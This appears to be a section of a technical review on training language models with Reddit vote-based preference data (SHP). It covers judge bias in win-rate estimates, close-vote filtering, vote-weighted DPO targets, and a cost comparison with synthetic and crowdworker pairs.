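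Symmetric errors are the most fragile assumption. Suppose that DPO makes answers longer and the judge likes long answers. It might then recognise 80% of the aligned model's better answers but only 64% of its worse ones, which still averages 72%. If DPO brought no real improvement, so that θ is 0.5, the measured rate would be

```
0.5 · 0.80 + 0.5 · 0.36 = 0.58
```

That is higher than any of the three averages on SHP.

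Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such differences occur in practice and can reverse a comparison. Two language models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and a third, Mistral Large, judged the answers. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one of the biology comparisons, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the better model as worse with high confidence.

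SteamSHP's value would be 0.44 if its errors are symmetric, but nobody has measured whether it differs between models trained on human labels and those trained on weak labels. Even a small difference could affect the comparison. If two methods both have a true rate of 65%, and the judge recognises 74% of one method's better answers and 70% of its worse ones, instead of 72% of each, that method's GRA rises by 2 points, more than twice the advantage of weighted over unweighted labels.

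SteamSHP-Large may be biased towards the weak labels because it and the weak annotators are all small models that learned from votes in the same communities, possibly from many of the same pairs. They may have picked up the same simple signs of a popular comment, such as a confident opening, and missed the same subtler ones. Where a weak annotator's label differs from the voters', it may therefore be closer to how SteamSHP would score the pair. Weak labels could then beat human labels on GRA without producing answers that Reddit's voters would like better. GPT-4's verdicts guard against this on the other three datasets, but the SHP results come from SteamSHP alone.

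### Is SHP "more complex"?

Afzali and colleagues don't define or measure complexity. Their scores don't support the description either, because scores from different judges can't be compared. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on human labels reached 78.8% on HH-RLHF, 78.1% on UltraFeedback and 64.2% on TL;DR, but averaged only 53.3% on the SHP communities. A Skywork reward model judged HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, one from the OpenAssistant project judged TL;DR, and SteamSHP judged SHP.

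A judge with SteamSHP's accuracy would measure a true rate of 78.8% as 62.7%, so its errors could account for about 16 of the 25 points between HH-RLHF and SHP. If SteamSHP were right on only 56% of the models' answers, its errors would account for the whole gap.

GRA can also be in the low fifties on other datasets. With human labels, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 53.4% on HH-RLHF and 51.8% on TL;DR. On HH-RLHF, GRA fell from 71.5% for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model to 56.9% for the 13-billion-parameter one. GRA can therefore differ between strong models on a single dataset by about as much as it differs between some datasets.

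One experiment bears on whether SHP's labels are less predictable. Afzali and colleagues trained five copies of OPT-125M, their smallest annotator, on the two halves of HH-RLHF, TL;DR, UltraFeedback and SHP, and plotted how confident each was about pairs it had not trained on. SHP's distribution broadly resembled those of HH-RLHF and TL;DR, but not UltraFeedback's. If Reddit's votes were unusually hard for a small model to predict, most of the confidence weights on SHP should have been close to zero. They evidently weren't, which fits the earlier evidence that models predict SHP's labels about as well as HH-RLHF's. This evidence is weak because a model can be confident and wrong, and the paper reports how often the annotators agreed with human labels on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, but not on SHP.

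The experiment does not address poor transfer between communities. Every annotator and every strong model was trained and tested in a single community, so the results don't show whether a model trained on a baking forum would satisfy readers of a philosophy forum. The stated purpose was to show that the method generalises across domains, and it does in the sense that the same recipe beat human labels on GRA in four different forums.

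It is fair to call SHP's material "more complex" because it covers many subjects and includes jokes and long arguments, but the experiment doesn't establish that SHP is harder to learn from.

### What a test by community would need

Researchers would have to score every dataset with the same judge to compare SHP with the others, preferably a judge that was not trained on Reddit votes. Within SHP, a better way to compare training methods would be to compare the finished models' answers directly, rather than measuring each model against its own SFT version.

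The test needs more questions, each counted once. A standard error of 1 point requires about 2,500 different questions, nearly seven times as many as any community's test file contains. GRA needs only questions, not votes, so a researcher could set aside 1,000 posts from a large community's training file and bring the standard error down to 1.6 points. Several training runs with different seeds would show how much of a difference between methods is due to chance. The code would help others repeat the work, but as of September 2026 Afzali and colleagues still promised it "soon" on their project page.

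Two extra training runs per community would help explain the present results. The first would isolate the effect of the weights by using labels from the annotator with the scoring layer but counting every pair equally. The second would use random labels. If these also produced a GRA of about 54% on askbaking, the bakers' votes contributed little to the human-label result there.

People would also have to judge some of the models' answers. Using a sample of human verdicts to correct SteamSHP's works badly because SteamSHP is so inaccurate. Suppose that people judge 400 pairs of answers, the true rate is 65%, and SteamSHP's accuracy is 72%. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, using those 400 verdicts to correct SteamSHP's results on 677 askphilosophy prompts leaves a standard error of nearly 7 points. The standard error is 2.4 points if the human verdicts are reported directly. Fiedler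 recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model in a comparison, which would require even more human labels.

To test transfer, models trained on each of the four communities need to answer questions from all four. The annotators should also be tested across communities, because a team with labels from one forum may want to use them in another. An experiment on HH-RLHF suggests that performance may fall when the annotator learns from a different mix of data than the strong model. Afzali and colleagues varied the annotator's mixture of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, while the strong model always trained on an even mixture. When the annotator's share of helpfulness pairs fell from 50% to 20%, GRA on helpfulness dropped from 63.6% to 60.5% with weights and from 58.9% to 54.8% without them. Transfer between communities would be a more extreme case, because an annotator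 trained only on askbaking's votes would see no askphilosophy pairs.

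## Training assistants on the votes: filtering, weighting and cost

SHP's makers suggest three precautions for training a preference model on noisy votes. A minimum score ratio removes close votes, which luck can easily decide. A cap on pairs per post stops a few busy threads from dominating the data. They also suggest training for few epochs (full passes through the data), because the same comments recur in SHP and are easy to memorise. They cite OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which suggests a single epoch for reward models.

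### Dropping close votes

The dataset's makers trained a model on askculinary pairs, keeping only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2 and no more than five pairs per post. Together, these filters made the model better at predicting all but the clearest votes, but that doesn't show that an assistant trained on the filtered pairs would write better answers.

The filter removes many pairs. In the askacademia thread about overlong presentations, a minimum ratio of 2 cuts the 13 pairs to four, with scores of 17 to 5, 7 to 2 (twice) and 4 to 2. That is already below the cap of five. The 4 to 2 pair still rests on a difference of two votes, and it would be removed if the rule were "more than 2" instead of "at least 2". Cui and colleagues used the stricter rule and the same cap to train their reward model UltraRM. They kept 198,556 SHP pairs, about half the dataset, and these made up about a quarter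 of UltraRM's training data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compares preference datasets, instead cut SHP-2 to 500,000 pairs at random, which saves computing time but leaves the share of close votes unchanged.

Pairs with close votes may do less harm than the advice implies. *WorldPM* divided StackExchange pairs into four bands by the difference in votes and trained a preference model on each. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models scored 70.3% for differences of one or two votes, 71.3% for three to five, 71.3% for six to ten, and 70.7% for eleven or more. StackExchange has stricter moderation than Reddit, so a narrow win there may mean more than one on Reddit.

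A simple calculation shows when dropping noisy pairs is worthwhile. Suppose that each pair adds about the same amount of random variation to training, and that pair i has a probability cᵢ of being labelled correctly. With n pairs, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is roughly

```
Σ (2·cᵢ − 1) / √n
```

With 10,000 correctly labelled pairs, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100. Adding 10,000 pairs whose labels are right 75% of the time raises it to 106, but if those labels are right only 65% of the time, it falls to 92. At full weight, the extra pairs help if more than about 71% of their labels are right. In the earlier Poisson example, three-quarters of the labels were right with one or two expected upvotes per answer, so a filter could discard pairs that would have helped. Giving the 75% pairs half weight raises the ratio further, to 112.

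Filtering also changes the mix of cases a model is trained on. *RA-DPO* (2026) trained models to detect sexist text, using pairs scored by how far annotators had agreed. When the training set was limited to 554 pairs, choosing the most reliable ones gave worse results than choosing at random. The results were no longer worse when the selection kept the original mix of unanimous and contested cases. The task is very different from SHP's, but a strict ratio filter on a small sample of Reddit votes could make results worse in the same way.

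A newer approach corrects doubtful labels instead of dropping them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses two reward models to decide whether to keep or reverse a label. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with only 69% and 57% when a single older reward model was used. On SHP, this method could reverse labels that accurately record the voters' preferences because the reward models score the other comment higher. The changed labels might suit someone building a chat assistant, but the data would no longer represent what Reddit's communities liked.

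### Vote counts as target probabilities

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, keep the close votes and make them count for less. Their method, vote-based preference optimization, replaces the hard label with a target probability:

```
p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)
```

Here v₁ and v₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected comments, and c is a constant, set to 1 in the main experiments. The formula gives a Bayesian estimate, p, of the share of people who prefer the first comment. The starting assumption is that this share is as likely to be above one half as below it. Each vote then counts as one person's choice between the two comments, and p is the mean of the updated distribution. A larger c keeps p closer to 0.5.

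The version based on DPO, called VDPO, uses the target in a two-sided loss:

```
loss = −p · log sigmoid(m) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−m)
```

The margin m is the quantity inside the sigmoid in the ordinary DPO loss. It measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other. Ordinary DPO is the case p = 1, where the loss keeps falling as m grows. With a lower p, the loss is smallest at m = log(p / (1 − p)), so training stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches that value.

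One SHP post in the paper asks why recipes contain so much sugar. Two of its comments have scores of 14 and 9. Adding one to each score gives a target of 15/25, or 0.6, and the best margin is 0.41. For the comments with scores of 101 and 9, the target is 0.91 and the best margin is 2.32. For those with scores of 15 and 14, the target is 0.52 and the best margin is 0.06. DPO would give all three pairs a target of 1.

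The formula measures how lopsided the vote was, which isn't the same as how certain the label is:

| Scores | Target, c = 0.3 | Target, c = 1 | Target, c = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 14 and 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 340 and 166 (the raspberry pair) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 101 and 9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

With c at 1, the 4-to-2 pair gets nearly the same target as the raspberry pair, although luck could easily have decided the 4-to-2 pair and almost certainly didn't decide the raspberry pair. Reddit voters can also upvote both comments, so the share of votes is not the share of people who prefer one answer. SHP's preferred comment came later and probably had fewer readers, so its share of the votes tends to understate how much those readers liked it.

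Cho and colleagues tested the method on SHP with two models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. Both had already learned to imitate answers from SHP, HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers then trained them for one epoch on at most five pairs per post. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of its SFT version on 20 questions from each of SHP's 18 communities and on 805 general instructions from AlpacaFarm. VIPO applies the vote-based target to IPO. cDPO assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, here 30%.

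| Model | Method | Win rate, SHP questions | Win rate, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| | cDPO | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| | VDPO | 53.4% | 57.1% |
| | IPO | 50.9% | 56.4% |
| | VIPO | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | DPO | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| | cDPO | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| | VDPO | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| | IPO | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| | VIPO | 49.6% | 51.7% |

The standard errors are about 2 points on SHP and 1.5 on AlpacaFarm, so most of the gains on Pythia are too small to distinguish from chance. The large gains are on LLaMA, where ordinary DPO made the model much worse. cDPO, which ignores the vote counts, also removes most of that damage, and using the counts seems to add about 3 points. When the judge's scores are adjusted for answer length, every LLaMA model in the table loses to the model it started from. VDPO's adjusted win rate is 41% on SHP's questions and just under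 50% on AlpacaFarm.

The choice of c is another reason for caution. On AlpacaFarm, VDPO's win rate for Pythia was 57.1% with c at 1 but 49.1% with c at 0.3, although the two settings give most pairs nearly the same target. This gap suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. Cho and colleagues also chose c using the AlpacaFarm prompts on which they report results, which favours their method.

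Vote counts can't correct a pair in which voters clearly favoured the less helpful answer. In an explainlikeimfive thread about why shower water feels different on the head and the body, a comment with 21 points tells the asker to google "human homunculus". Another, with 9 points, explains that hair absorbs some of the heat and slows the change in temperature. VPO gives the first comment a target of 0.69, and a filter requiring a score ratio of at least 2 would keep the pair. Cho and colleagues found that their IPO model wrote engaging answers that didn't do the task. For example, when asked for the sentiment of a tweet praising a paper, it included "You're a jerk" in its reply. They suspect that popular but unhelpful comments in the training data caused this behaviour.

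A later version, *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2026), appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026 and extends the method to reward models. (Wang, Li and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated method of training models to reason, based on usable information.) Other researchers have turned votes into soft labels with more suitable data, from annotators who compared the two answers, as VPO's formula assumes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) both use the share of annotators who chose each answer, and the latter counts a tie as half a vote for each side. Even with such data, information about the strength of a preference may not help much. *ResponseRank* (2025) gave a reward model data on whether annotators' preferences were slight or clear, and its accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by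 only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

### Human and synthetic pairs at the same cost

All these methods assume that the votes are worth training on. Banerjee and colleagues compared SHP with other data sources for training a chat assistant and found that SHP made the models worse.

They asked how to spend a fixed budget. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on human or synthetic preference pairs, with two epochs of SFT on the preferred answers followed by two of DPO. They priced each human pair at $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers in an earlier project. For the synthetic data, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote conversations as randomly chosen personas and produced two possible final replies for each conversation. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times, and the majority decided the label. This cost about one cent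 per pair, nearly all of it for the judging.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

The human preference data for helpfulness came from SHP, HH-RLHF and Nvidia's HelpSteer3, which is described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). For HelpSteer3, seventeen language models wrote the answers, and three to five annotators compared each pair on a six-step scale, following written guidelines and giving a short reason. The team kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely, which partly explains the very high agreement between annotators. Banerjee and colleagues used only the 18,638 pairs covering general questions.

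In the test, each trained model answered 2,048 prompts from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, and gpt-oss-20b compared that model's answers with the replies HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had preferred.

Synthetic data worked well on a very small budget. Olmo's win rate reached 87.6%, though it fell to 79.4% at $1,000. Models trained on a few hundred HelpSteer3 pairs stayed close to the untrained baseline, but results kept improving as the budget grew. With 10,000 pairs, Llama and Qwen beat their best results with synthetic data, while Olmo did not. Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic pairs did not, on average, beat using only the better of the two.

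With SHP, by contrast, win rates levelled off or declined as the budget rose, and fell below the untrained baseline for all three models. The paper plots these rates but does not list them. Models trained on HH-RLHF scored between those trained on SHP and those trained on HelpSteer3, although one of the paper's tables lists HH-RLHF as used only for testing. Repeating each run with a different seed and sample of data did not change the order of the sources.

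Banerjee and colleagues also applied the usual remedies, taking SHP pairs only from the four subreddits that Afzali and colleagues had chosen, requiring a score ratio above 2, and using one pair per post. These restrictions did not close the gap for any model. Banerjee and colleagues applied all three together, so the effect of each one is unknown.

### Why SHP did badly

Banerjee and colleagues offer three explanations. First, Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness. Second, SHP's answers are forum comments, so SFT teaches a style that the judge does not reward. Third, the models trained on SHP wrote answers of very uneven length, which suggests that the dataset's examples are less consistent. Because the remedies failed, the researchers conclude that the problem lies in the votes, not the choice of topics.

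The failed remedies are weaker evidence that the votes are the problem. A ratio filter removes many of the labels that were due to luck, so it should have helped if random noise were the main problem. But it can't remove a consistent taste for jokes or turn forum comments into an assistant's replies, so its failure is consistent with either explanation.

*WorldPM* provides better evidence about the votes because it trained models only to choose between answers, not to write like forum users. It used 800,000 pairs each from Reddit and StackExchange. The Reddit model matched people's choices between chatbots' answers only 55.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the StackExchange model. On RMB, a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4, the Reddit model scored 59.5% and the StackExchange model 76.7%. Reddit's votes therefore seem a poor guide to what chatbot users want. However, *WorldPM* did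 not use SHP's pairs, and it ignored posting times when forming its own. StackExchange's answers are also forum posts ranked by votes, so neither voting nor forum writing is enough to explain Reddit's weak result.

The style of the answers probably matters too, because almost everything in the test favoured a chat assistant. The prompts came from conversations with a chatbot, often with several turns, while SHP has only single questions and replies. The models were told to act as a helpful assistant, and the judge was told that the responses came from "a chatbot that was designed to be helpful and harmless". HelpSteer3 also contains chatbot conversations. Banerjee and colleagues gave the synthetic data a further advantage by modelling it on HH-RLHF and filtering it to match HH-RLHF's distribution of lengths. But a matching style can't fully explain the results, because HH-RLHF's own training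 pairs did worse than HelpSteer3.

Results from other studies suggest that the outcome depends on the test. When Karouzos and colleagues trained the same Llama model on askengineers, it became clearly better at answering that forum's questions, and Olmo hardly got worse. Pythia's results in the VPO study also show that SHP's preferences can improve answers to general instructions, at least in a model that has already learned from chat data. The LLaMA results in the same study are much less encouraging.

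A direct test would be to do SFT on chat replies and use SHP only for DPO. If the models still fell below the baseline, the votes would be the more likely cause. Measuring the win rate after SFT would also show whether the drop occurs during SFT or DPO.

The lengths of the answers look more like a symptom than a separate cause. These are the averages in tokens:

| Training data | Mean | Median |
|---|---:|---:|
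| none | 372 | 146 |
| HelpSteer3 | 288 | 159 |
| SHP | 244 | 81 |
| synthetic | 82 | 53 |

Models trained on SHP usually gave short answers, but a few answers were so long that the mean length was three times the median. Reddit comments similarly range from one-liners to essays, so the models may have learned to imitate that range.

The amount of data could also matter. The largest run used 10,000 pairs, under 3% of SHP's 348,718 training pairs, and the runs at $1,000 or less used fewer than 800. A small amount of good human data can also make a model worse at first. On a separate summarization test, Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 of OpenAI's TL;DR pairs, but was 42% with 6,000 pairs and 53% with 12,000. A fall below the baseline therefore doesn't prove that the labels are bad. But over the same range of sizes, results improved with HelpSteer3 while they levelled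 off or declined with SHP, and these experiments show no sign that SHP's results would recover with more data.

The price of $1.30 per pair is notional for SHP, because Reddit users voted without pay and anyone can download the labels for free. At that price, SHP's training pairs would cost about $453,000. Banerjee and colleagues describe $1.30 as the cost of commissioning similar data today, not what each dataset originally cost. It may be far too low for specialist work. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues put an expert's comparison at $10 to $30. The correct price would greatly affect how many SHP pairs a team could afford, but it wouldn't raise the win rate for any given number, so even free data isn't worth using if training on it makes the assistant worse.

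The study gives anyone building a general chat assistant with SFT and DPO a good reason not to start with 10,000 SHP pairs, even filtered ones. It doesn't show that the votes are useless for training a reward model, or an assistant that answers questions in one of these communities. It also doesn't test SHP as a benchmark, because none of the evaluation prompts came from SHP. Even if SHP is a poor source of training examples for chatbots, it could still be useful for comparing alignment methods if the judge can recognise what its communities value.
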